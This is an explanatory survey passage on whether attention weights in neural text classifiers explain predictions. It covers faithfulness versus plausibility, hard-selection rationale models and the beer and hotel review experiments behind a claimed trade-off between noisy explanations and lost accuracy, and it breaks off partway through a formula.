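# Attention as an explanation of text classifiers: noisy rationales, lost accuracy and the evidence for a trade-off

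## How an attention classifier weights words, and what counts as a rationale

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative to a film review, business or world news to an article, or acute or chronic anaemia to a hospital discharge summary. Many neural classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word's representation a weight between 0 and 1. The weights over a text sum to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the representations. Because there is one weight per word and the weights are easy to extract, researchers began to treat the words with the largest weights as the reason for the prediction. Several papers disputed this practice in 2019, and researchers still disagree about it. Other researchers built classifiers that delete most of the text before predicting, so that only the remaining words can affect the prediction.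 Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019) argued in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* that both approaches often lead to explanations full of irrelevant words or to less accurate predictions.

Attention came to text classification from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a model that searches the source sentence for the parts relevant to the next word of the translation. The search is "soft", meaning that the model doesn't have to select a definite segment. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, used the same kind of layer to predict star ratings and topics.

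### From words to a label

The classifier starts by looking up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each word. An encoder then replaces each of these with a new vector, hᵢ for the word at position i, that usually mixes in information from the surrounding words. In most of the studies in this debate the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that passes over the text once in each direction while keeping a running memory. The attention layer computes a score eᵢ for each hᵢ, converts the scores into weights αᵢ, and uses the weights to blend all the vectors into a single vector c. A last layer turns c into a probability for each label. In symbols, the attention layer does this:

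eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W hᵢ + b)

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

In the top line, the matrix W and the vector b recombine the numbers in hᵢ, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying each result by the matching entry of v and adding the products (the raised T marks this kind of product) gives one number, the score. The model learns W, b and v together with the rest of the network. In the standard set-up, training rewards only correct labels and includes no information about which words matter.

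This formula is called additive attention because the version used in translation adds another term inside the tanh for a "query", such as the state of the translation so far. A review on its own has no query, so designers of classifiers either train a fixed one, which amounts to the b above, or leave the term out (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). Another formula, scaled dot-product attention, multiplies each hᵢ by the query directly. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, got broadly the same results with both formulas.

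The middle line is the softmax function. Taking exp makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose the text is "the plot drags" and the scores are 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the encoder gives each word a single number instead of a vector, and that negative numbers indicate a bad review.

| Word | Score e | exp(e) | Weight α | Encoder output h |
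|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| plot | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| drags | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.54 | −2.0 |

The blend, c, is 0.13 × 0.2 + 0.33 × (−0.5) + 0.54 × (−2.0), or about −1.22. If the last layer is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−c)), the probability of "positive" is 0.23 and that of "negative" is 0.77.

### Reading a rationale off the weights

A rationale is a set of words taken from the input and offered as the reason for the prediction. A top-k rationale keeps the k words with the largest weights, which here means "drags" for k = 1 and "plot drags" for k = 2. A heatmap shades each word according to its weight, so "drags" would be darkest and "the" nearly white. Yang and colleagues printed heatmaps of restaurant reviews in which "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible" stood out, and said that attention gives insight into which words contribute to the decision.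 Jain and Wallace show a heatmap of a negative film review in which "waste" is dark, and admit that it is tempting to hold that word largely responsible for the prediction.

Softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, because exp of any number is positive, so someone has to decide which words count as the rationale. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) describes the usual remedy of picking a threshold and treating anything below it as zero. Its own alternative, sparsemax, can produce true zeros, and would turn the scores above into 0, 0.25 and 0.75. A threshold changes which words are shown, but the classifier still used every word. In a review of 150 words, the 140 left out of a top-10 rationale may together hold more weight than the ten included. The number of words to keep, k, is also chosen from outside the classifier. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues,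 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting words, sets k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset.

The weight multiplies hᵢ, and by that stage the vector for "drags" may already contain a good deal of information about "plot". One of Bastings and Filippova's main objections is that the weights describe one point in the computation, after information from different words may have mixed. In a review that calls a film "not good", the encoder could store the negation in the vector for "good", and the heatmap would then highlight "good" as the reason for a negative label.

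Yang and colleagues tested how much the weights add to the prediction by comparing their attention model with a version that weighted all words and sentences equally. On restaurant reviews from 2013, with five possible ratings, accuracy was 68.2% with attention and 67.0% without it. Attention improved accuracy on all six of their datasets, but an encoder with a plain average on top already achieved most of that accuracy.

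### Soft and hard selection

Ordinary attention is a form of soft selection, in which the model weights the words but still reads all of them. Hard selection keeps some words and deletes the rest. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) set the pattern for hard selection with neural networks in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They required a rationale to be "short and sufficient", meaning that the chosen words alone should lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text.

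Such a model has two parts. The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of staying in; a random draw then fixes a value zₜ for each word, 1 for keep and 0 for delete. The predictor is a separate network that receives the kept words and predicts the label from them. The two train together, on labels alone, to minimise the prediction error plus a charge for every word kept and a further charge for every switch between keeping and deleting, Σ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁|. Because a yes-or-no choice gives training no smooth slope to follow, the method samples a few selections per text and makes the cheaper ones more likely. (Terminology varies. Lei and colleagues call the predictor an "encoder", and DeYoung and colleagues call the generator an "encoder" and the predictor a "decoder".)

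If the generator keeps only "drags", the predictor never receives "the plot". DeYoung and colleagues regard hard-selection models as faithful by construction because anyone can see which words the predictor received. Whether that is enough depends on the definition of faithfulness.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing, which most experiments test by checking whether it matches what people would have marked themselves.

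An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these heatmaps than without them, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong predictions, but no heatmap would show anything true about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings like a courtroom, where a judge might mistake a convincing explanation of a reoffending score for a faithful one.

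Hard selection can produce the reverse case, a rationale that shows exactly what the predictor read but that no reader would accept as a reason. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how a generator and a predictor can end up using a code. The generator, which receives the whole text, predicts the label, then selects a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor gets the label right from the punctuation mark.

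The same case shows how little "faithful by construction" can guarantee, because the generator used the words that settled the label but left them out of the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any such guarantee as a claim to test. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and counterexamples can always be found. It would be useful to show that a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

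### How researchers score rationales and predictions

Rationale precision is the share of selected words that fall inside the text that human annotators marked. Lei and colleagues computed it on 994 beer reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it covers, such as smell. If a model picks ten words to explain its smell rating and nine are in sentences about smell, precision is 90%. The measure is coarse because even a comma in the right sentence counts as correct. A model can also raise its score by selecting only the few words most likely to fall inside the marked text, so a fair comparison keeps the number of selected words roughly equal.

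DeYoung and colleagues add recall, the share of the marked words that the rationale contains. For soft weights, which have no natural cut-off, they plot precision against recall at every cut-off and report the area under the curve. People do not agree perfectly on what to mark. On the benchmark's film reviews, individual annotators matched the majority with an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.80. All these scores measure plausibility and cannot establish faithfulness. If a model reaches a wrong label for a silly reason, its explanation should show that reason, even though annotators would never have marked it.

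For faithfulness the standard tests delete words and watch the prediction. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives, on the full text x, to the label it predicts. Write r for the rationale and x∖r for the text without it. DeYoung and colleagues define:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

In both formulas m keeps track of the same label. High comprehensiveness is good, since it means that removing the rationale hurt the prediction. Sufficiency runs the other way: it is the confidence lost when the model sees only the rationale, so low is good. In the example, take "drags" as the rationale. Without it, softmax splits the weight between "the" and "plot" at 0.29 and 0.71, and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.77 to 0.57, for a comprehensiveness of 0.20. With "drags" alone the probability rises to 0.88. Sufficiency is therefore −0.11: the model is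 surer without the other two words. (A real encoder would also change its output for each word once the neighbours had gone.)

For soft weights, the benchmark repeats the deletion with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.06 for a random ordering of the words, 0.13 for attention weights and 0.19 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. Attention was therefore less faithful than LIME on these reviews, but it was more plausible because it agreed better with the human marks, with an area under the curve of 0.42 against 0.28.

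Comprehensiveness also detects the punctuation code, because deleting the full stop leaves everything in the review that reveals its sentiment. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* turns this into a training method by adding a third network that tries to predict the label from the words outside the rationale, while the generator learns to leave no words there that would help it.

The deletion tests also have weaknesses. A text with words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may drop because the input is strange, as Bastings and Filippova point out. Scores from different models are also hard to compare. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two toy models that each add up four inputs, all equal to 1. The first multiplies the inputs by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second by 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. These multipliers are the correct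 explanation of each model. Yet when the inputs are removed one at a time, most important first, the average drop is 0.75 for the first model, which spreads its reliance across the inputs, and 0.90 for the second, which concentrates it. The paper proposes rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text.

Researchers still rely on these tests. Sun's (2026) Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the common way to measure the faithfulness of highlighted words. It recommends treating them as specific diagnostics and reading them alongside other properties.

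Prediction quality needs a separate measure. Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label, but it can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. If 90% of reviews are positive, a program that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 90%. F1 can also score labels. For the positive label, precision is the share of the model's "positive" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of truly positive reviews that it finds. Macro F1 is usually the average of the F1 scores for each label. The program that always answers "positive" has a macro F1 of only 0.47, because its F1 on negative reviews is zero.

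"Noisy" has two measurable senses in this literature. A rationale is noisy if many of its words have no bearing on the label, which lowers its precision. It is also noisy if it consists of scattered fragments, which the switch count from hard selection measures. Keeping the middle three of five words takes two switches, while keeping the first, third and fifth takes four. Antognini and colleagues show a beer review in which an attention model's highlighting jumps between aspects of the beer 56 times, compared with 3 for their own model. That is a single review, and they trained their own model with a penalty on such jumps and the attention model without one. Neither sense measures faithfulness, because if a classifier does draw on scattered words, a tidy rationale would misdescribe it.

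### The claim of a trade-off

In their abstract, Antognini and colleagues write that attention and rationale methods often result in "a tradeoff between noisy explanations or a drop in accuracy". But their more detailed statements attribute the noise and the drop in accuracy to different kinds of model.

They describe attention's explanations as many short, noisy word sequences. Extracting a rationale from the attention weights doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the model has already classified the text using all of its words.

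Accuracy drops mainly under hard selection. A predictor that receives perhaps a tenth of the words has less information, although removing distracting words could in principle help it. Antognini and colleagues found that their hard-selection model had a lower macro F1 than every attention model they tested, on both beer and hotel reviews. They attribute this at least partly to the way ratings for different aspects of the same beer or hotel tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard for a generator to learn which words belong to which rating.

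## Four views on whether attention explains a prediction

Researchers hold four main views on whether attention weights explain a prediction. Critics argue that nobody should present the weights as reasons for a prediction. Defenders reply that the weights can be an explanation, depending on what one expects of an explanation. A third group prefers to build models that first select some of the words and then predict from those alone. A fourth group argues that particular model designs force a choice between noisy explanations and lower accuracy, and that better designs can avoid it. Some researchers have argued for more than one of these views.

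### The case against presenting weights as reasons

Jain and Wallace wrote that many papers assumed the words with large attention weights are responsible for the output, but that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested this. They included themselves in the criticism, since one of them had earlier presented a form of attention as a source of interpretability. They set out two conditions that one might expect the weights to meet if they explain predictions faithfully.

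One condition is that the weights agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and with leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. If a word has a large attention weight but deleting the word barely changes the output, the weight is hard to defend as a measure of importance.

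The other condition is that different attention weights lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this on the film review in which "waste" has a large weight. They kept the rest of the trained classifier fixed and replaced its attention weights for this review with a very different set that emphasised "was", and the prediction hardly changed. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would conclude that "was" had determined the prediction, and Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. If both sets of weights lead to the same output, each is an equally plausible explanation.

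In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call these conditions consistency and exclusivity. Jain and Wallace qualify both. On consistency, they argue that repeated disagreement with several measures should worry people who rely on attention, but they do not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they admit that any required level of agreement is subjective. On exclusivity, they concede that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the replacement weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. In that case they would want the model to highlight all of them, but they accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

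Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention than Jain and Wallace did. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with the importance of the original words, so attention could fail because the encoder had already mixed the words together. Serrano and Smith tested only whether the weights rank the encoder's outputs, the vectors hᵢ, by their importance to the decision. If the ranking is good, removing vectors in order, starting with the highest-weighted, should soon change the predicted label. If a different ranking changes the label after fewer removals, the attention weights ranked some of the most important vectors too low.

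They concluded that the weights are only "noisy predictors" of importance even by this low standard, and that nobody should treat them as justification for a decision. They also worried that if a decision depends on hundreds of words at once, even a perfect list of those words would do little to help a person understand it. They did not rule out that attention is interpretable in some other way.

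### Attribution methods as a replacement

Bastings and Filippova complain that papers in this debate often don't state what an explanation is for and who will use it. Usually the goal is to find out which input words mattered most, and the implied user is a developer, who needs to know what the model really does even if it looks foolish. They argue that there is no good reason to choose attention for this goal and this user, because feature attribution methods (which they call saliency methods) are designed to identify those words.

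One simple attribution method multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's input vector. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how much a change in the word would change the output. Multiplying it by the vector estimates what the word contributed. Other methods average the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, or blank out one word at a time. Unlike attention weights, all these methods typically cover the whole computation from input words to prediction. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them directly. Computing gradients takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

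Attribution methods also have faults. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some give unintuitive results, and that one score per word can hardly explain how a deep network combined the words. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a more damaging test on image classifiers. Researchers scrambled a classifier's learned parameters, or trained it on random labels, and then applied gradient-based attribution methods. Most of the methods produced pictures much like those for a properly trained classifier, even though the altered classifiers had no sensible reasoning to explain. Later work traced part of this effect to the structure of the networks, so the test is not conclusive evidence against the methods.

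Nobody knows the correct attribution for ordinary texts, so it is hard to tell which method to trust. This also weakens the consistency condition. Chaszczewicz cites Neely and colleagues, who object that agreement with another method is a good test only if the other method is nearly ideal.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the papers that followed the original dispute and gives two further answers to Bastings and Filippova. The first is that models learn attention to improve accuracy anyway, so it would be useful to get explanations from it without additional tools. The second is that the debate has prompted researchers to develop forms of attention that explain more. These are good reasons to keep working on attention, but they give developers no reason to prefer ordinary attention weights to attribution scores today.

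### The case for attention as one explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter find Jain and Wallace's consistency experiments convincing and agree that people may misuse attention weights. They object to the exclusivity condition and to the way Jain and Wallace tested it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that an attention distribution is "not a primitive", meaning that one cannot treat the weights as separate from the rest of the model. A trained layer computes them, and the encoder and the last layer were trained together with it. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights after training, separately for each text. This shows that the last step of the computation could produce the same prediction with the emphasis on "was", but not that any trained model would weight the review that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter want a complete model whose own attention layer produces the alternative weights across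 a whole dataset. They also want to know how much the weights differ between ordinary training runs, because an alternative that differs no more than that is unremarkable.

Grimsley and colleagues, as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, make a related argument from the philosophy of science. A causal explanation requires that one could change the supposed cause while holding everything else fixed, which they say is impossible for attention inside a neural network. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour. If they are right, experiments that overwrite the weights cannot settle the question either, because those experiments rely on the same kind of intervention.

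Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Researchers who show attention weights are offering an explanation and need not claim that it is the only one. It is also unsurprising that other weights give the same output. In the example "the plot drags", the blend c was −1.22 and "drags" had the largest weight, 0.54. If "the" instead has a weight of 0, "plot" 0.52 and "drags" 0.48, the blend is 0.52 × (−0.5) + 0.48 × (−2.0), which is again −1.22. The prediction is identical, but "plot" is now the top word. The three weights have to meet only two requirements, a sum of 1 and a blend of −1.22, and infinitely many combinations meet both. A long review has more weights, so it leaves far more freedom.

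The same arithmetic shows that attention weights can misrepresent a word's importance. With the new weights, "drags" still contributes most to the blend (−0.96, compared with −0.26 for "plot") because its vector is so strongly negative, but a heatmap of the weights would put "plot" first. Swapping the weights therefore changes the apparent explanation more than it changes what the model relies on.

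Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. People often justify their past actions with a story that makes sense but doesn't accurately record what went on in their brains. If a model's explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that other explanations exist. Researchers would then have to ask people whether the heatmaps are convincing, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If the explanation has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity matters, because when a model can reach the same prediction with very different attention weights, the weights don't show how it gets from input to output. They advise caution to anyone who hopes to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

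Settling for plausibility is risky. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, whereas a system built for plausibility is designed to persuade. If the decision is wrong, persuasion makes the mistake harder to spot. Bibal and colleagues describe how Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to give gendered words little attention weight while still relying on them. The heatmaps misled people into thinking the classifiers were unbiased.

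Bibal and colleagues did not find a general answer in the literature. They report that researchers from different areas often fail to cite one another. They also report that most papers test only one or two tasks, with different encoders, which makes the results hard to compare. They consider how to measure faithfulness an open question. A year later, Chaszczewicz described the debate as ongoing.

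### Predicting only from selected words

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that presenting attention heatmaps as explanations is misleading when the encoder has mixed information from different words. They instead use hard selection, the approach of Lei and colleagues, which guarantees that only the selected words inform the prediction, however complicated the predictor is.

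The main drawback of Lei and colleagues' method is that training the generator and the predictor together is unstable. Jain and colleagues split the work into three steps:

1. They train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it only to score the words, for example by attention weight or gradient.
2. They turn the scores into a selection by keeping either the k highest-scoring words or the stretch of k consecutive words with the highest total.
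3. They train a separate predictor that only ever receives the selected words.

Attention can still be useful in this scheme for proposing words, but it is no longer the explanation. Bad proposals will make the predictor less accurate, but the rationale will still be exactly what the predictor read. The approach remains in use. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes the same division between a generator and a predictor, with a target for the proportion of words to keep and a penalty for scattered selections.

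Jain and colleagues concede that their guarantee covers only which part of the text the predictor used. They cannot readily say why the method selected those words, and they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses them. The first gap is more serious because the choice of words can itself encode the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term Trojan explanations for cases such as the code in which a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative", and they describe several others. The generator could select words near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for another, so that the predictor need not use the words' meaning. It could also select nothing informative whenever one label applies, and the predictor would learn to give that label by default. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the pattern of kept and deleted positions often predicted the models' decisions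 better than chance. They note that nothing in the method prevents the predictors from using this pattern, though the result does not prove that they do.

A rationale can also look reasonable and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label in the training data than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Suppose also that training rewards the generator for selecting words that people would mark, and that people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The generator can then infer a negative label from "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor. Because the generator selects "disappointed" only after inferring a negative label, the predictor learns that the word is a reliable sign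 of a negative review. A person reading the rationale would see an innocent misreading of one word, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues more generally that a sufficiently powerful generator can make the prediction itself and encode it in the words it selects, in which case the rationale is no easier to interpret than an ordinary classifier. Training the parts separately, as Jain and colleagues do, should make it harder for them to learn a shared code. But the problem remains, because the classifier that scores the words has access to the whole text and was trained on the labels. In tests, Jacovi and Goldberg found signs of this problem in Jain and colleagues' method too.

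Jacovi and Goldberg also question the loss of accuracy that is common in hard-selection models, since people can point to the passages that support a decision without becoming worse at deciding. They therefore propose selecting words after the prediction instead of before it. The predictor classifies the full text, and a second component then searches for a set of words on which the same predictor gives the same answer. The system checks that the answers match. Selecting words cannot lower accuracy, because the prediction comes from the full text. The selected words are evidence for the prediction, but not necessarily everything the predictor used.

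This is a weaker guarantee. Many different sets of words can pass the check, which brings back the problem of exclusivity, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a trivial choice like the single word "nice" might pass. They respond by explaining why the predictor gave one label rather than another. If a news classifier labels an article "science" where the user expected "business", the user marks the words that seem to support "business". If the predictor also predicts "business" from those words alone, the system searches for the smallest addition that changes the prediction back to "science".

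### Removing the choice through better design

Antognini and colleagues believe that a model can have both clean rationales and high accuracy. They blame the shortcomings of hard selection on its yes-or-no choices and on training a separate model for each rating. In the sentence "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", the word "room" is relevant to the ratings for the room, its cleanliness and the hotel's location. A model that must either keep or delete each word for one rating at a time cannot represent this overlap well.

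Their own model divides each word's relevance among all the ratings, plus a category for irrelevant words. Each word's shares add up to 1, whereas ordinary attention weights add up to 1 over the whole text. Penalties on the number of relevant words and on jumps between ratings encourage longer, tidier passages. They write that interpretability "does not come at a cost" in this approach.

The design avoids part of the mixing problem, because the model applies the shares to the words' original vectors before the encoder combines them. But the component that computes the shares has read the whole text, so the objection that a selection can carry the label still applies. The shares are also soft, so a word that mostly concerns taste, and so is absent from the rationale for smell, may still slightly influence the smell rating.

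In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) borrow a distinction from older statistical work on choosing a model's variables. A filter scores the variables and discards the low-scoring ones, while an embedded method makes the selection part of the model. A top-k attention rationale comes from a filter. Treviso and Martins use an embedded method instead, replacing softmax with sparsemax or a milder relative, 1.5-entmax, so that some weights can be exactly zero. The words with non-zero weights are the rationale. Since these functions need no random yes-or-no draws, the model can train in the usual way, which makes them a simpler alternative to a generator and predictor.

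Giving a word zero attention weight is not the same as deleting it, because the encoder may already have mixed information from that word into the representations of other words. Bibal and colleagues cite Meister and colleagues, who found that pushing attention towards sparse weights can make it less faithful as an explanation.

Treviso and Martins also propose judging an explanation by how well it communicates. An explainer sends a few words from the text to a "layperson", which can be a human or a simple model, and the layperson guesses what the classifier predicted. The score is the share of texts on which the guess matches the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. This is a useful measure, but an explainer and a layperson trained together could also score well by using a secret code. To discourage this, Treviso and Martins ban very common function words from the messages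 and hide the classifier's prediction from the explainer for much of the joint training.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses a single model that outputs a probability and a soft rationale for each label. Bibal and colleagues favour supervised attention, in which people mark important words and training moves the attention weights towards those marks. They cite several studies in which this also improved accuracy. Supervision should certainly make attention more plausible, but agreement with human marks cannot show that the weights are faithful.

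### The factual questions

Experiments cannot decide what people should expect of an explanation. They can help with the following questions, on which the four views also differ:

- How noisy are attention rationales, and how accurate are the alternatives, when both kinds of model work on the same beer and hotel reviews?
- Do attention weights agree with gradients and leave-one-out about which words matter?
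- Can very different weights give the same prediction, and would a trained attention layer ever produce them?
- How much accuracy does a model lose by predicting from selected words alone?
- Can changes in training make attention cleaner or more faithful without lowering accuracy?
- Do findings from the classifiers of 2019 hold for transformers, the networks behind today's large language models?

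## Beer and hotel reviews: the comparison behind the trade-off claim

Much of the evidence that attention produces noisy rationales comes from online reviews with several ratings each. BeerAdvocate reviewers score a beer separately for appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. They usually discuss these aspects in different sentences, so researchers can count how many words in a rationale for the smell rating are off topic. Lei and colleagues used these reviews to compare attention with hard selection. Antognini and colleagues later used them, together with hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, to test their own model against both methods.

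In both studies, attention selected more off-topic words than the competing models did. It also lost almost no accuracy, whereas hard selection lost accuracy on the hotel reviews. But the two studies used different training data, and in both of them the competing models were trained to select few words and keep them together, while attention was not. These differences may explain much of the noise in attention's selections.

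### Hard selection against attention on beer reviews

The BeerAdvocate collection contains about 1.58 million reviews, averaging 145 words each. Lei and colleagues rescaled the ratings from 0 to 5 stars to a range of 0 to 1, and their models predict this number instead of a label. They used the 994 reviews with labelled sentences only for testing.

The average correlation between two ratings of the same beer, including the overall score, was 63.5%, and between taste and the overall score it was 79.1%. Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse a model that has to learn which words belong to which rating, so they built a separate training set for each aspect. For smell, they fitted a linear regression to predict the smell rating from the other four, then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors. A review that gave five stars for smell and two for everything else would be a strong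 candidate. Each of these "decorrelated" sets has 80,000 to 90,000 reviews. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall score was above 50% even after this selection.

Their hard-selection model learns by minimising the following cost, averaged over the selections that the generator might draw:

cost = ‖ŷ(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the review, y is the true rating, ŷ(z, x) is the predictor's rating, and zₜ is 1 for a kept word and 0 for a deleted one. The first term is the squared error, λ₁ is the penalty for each kept word, and λ₂ is the penalty for each switch between kept and deleted words. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and made λ₂ twice as large.

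These penalties are small, but so are the prediction errors. With λ₁ = 0.0003, keeping ten consecutive words in the middle of a review adds 10 × 0.0003 to the loss for the words and 2 × 0.0006 for the switches, or 0.0042 in total. Keeping ten isolated words takes 20 switches and adds 0.015. The difference, 0.0108, is larger than the mean squared error of the best network that Lei and colleagues trained on full reviews, which was 0.0087. Training therefore strongly favors selecting phrases.

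The comparison uses a standard attention model and takes its top-k words as the rationale, with k set so that it selects about as many words as the generator. For appearance, with about 13% of words selected, rationale precision was 80.6% for attention and 96.3% for the generator. With 7% selected, it was 88.4% and 95.1% for smell, and 65.3% and 80.2% for palate. In an average review, 7% is about ten words, so for palate, three or four of the words attention selected came from sentences about something else, compared with two of the generator's.

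Attention was still far more precise than a linear model that scores single words and pairs of words, which reached 38.3, 21.6 and 24.9% on the same aspects. Lei and colleagues also tried a simpler generator that decides whether to keep each word without considering which others it has already kept. Its precision was 94.8, 93.8 and 79.3%, so the advantage over attention doesn't depend on the more elaborate generator.

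Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) reproduced the generator's result in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, where their rebuilt model scored 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5%. Their own hard-selection model, HardKuma, which is easier to train, reached 98.1, 96.8 and 89.8%. They copied the attention model's figures from Lei and colleagues instead of rebuilding it, and Antognini and colleagues did the same. The attention figures of 80.6, 88.4 and 65.3% therefore appear in three publications but come from a single experiment.

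### How the Multi-Target Masker works

Antognini and colleagues wanted one model that could learn from ordinary reviews, without decorrelated training sets, and explain every rating at once. Their Multi-Target Masker works as follows:

1. A recurrent network, the masker, reads the review and produces a vector for each word that takes its context into account.
2. A small layer turns each vector into a set of probabilities, one for each aspect and one for "irrelevant". For beer there are five: appearance, smell, palate, taste and irrelevant. During training the model adds random noise at this step, with a setting that pushes most of a word's probability onto one or two classes.
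3. The model makes a copy of the review for each aspect, in which it multiplies each word's original vector by the word's probability for that aspect. A word with a probability of 0.9 for smell enters the smell copy almost at full strength, and one with 0.05 almost disappears from it. There is no copy for the irrelevant class.
4. A convolutional network, which scans short runs of words, reads each copy, and a small classifier for each aspect predicts whether its rating is positive or negative.
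5. The rationale for an aspect consists of the words for which that aspect is the most probable class.

The invented numbers below illustrate how these probabilities, which sum to 1 for each word, differ from attention weights, which sum to 1 over the text. The example uses the phrase "smells sweet and tastes fruity" and, for simplicity, only two aspects.

| Word | Attention weight for smell | Masker: smell | Masker: taste | Masker: irrelevant |
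|---|---|---|---|---|
| smells | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| sweet | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| and | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| tastes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| fruity | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Attention divides a fixed total weight among the words, so if the reviewer had written another thirty words about the smell, the weights of "smells" and "sweet" would have had to shrink. The masker instead divides probability among the aspects, separately for each word, so every word in a long passage about smell can have a probability of 0.9 for that aspect.

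This competition suits beer reviews, but it fits poorly with Antognini and colleagues' argument that yes-or-no selection handles a word like "room" badly because the word matters to three hotel ratings at once. If "room" is equally relevant to all three, their own model can give it a probability of at most a third for each. A word enters an aspect's rationale only if that aspect is its most probable class, so "room" will normally appear in just one of the three rationales.

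Two penalties shape the masks during training. Write pₜ for the list of probabilities of word t, pₜ,₀ for its probability of being irrelevant, n for the number of words and A for the number of aspects. The length penalty is:

s = (1/n) Σₜ (1 − pₜ,₀)

length penalty = −λ log s − (1 − λ) log(1 − s)

Here s is the average probability that a word is relevant to any aspect. The penalty is smallest when s equals λ, which Antognini and colleagues set to 0.15 for beer and 0.10 for hotels. In the example above, s is 0.80, so the penalty would push the model to treat more words as irrelevant. Unlike the per-word penalty in Lei and colleagues' training objective, this one also discourages the model from selecting too few words.

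The continuity penalty is:

d = (1/n) Σₜ ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖₁ / (A + 1)

continuity penalty = −log(1 − d)

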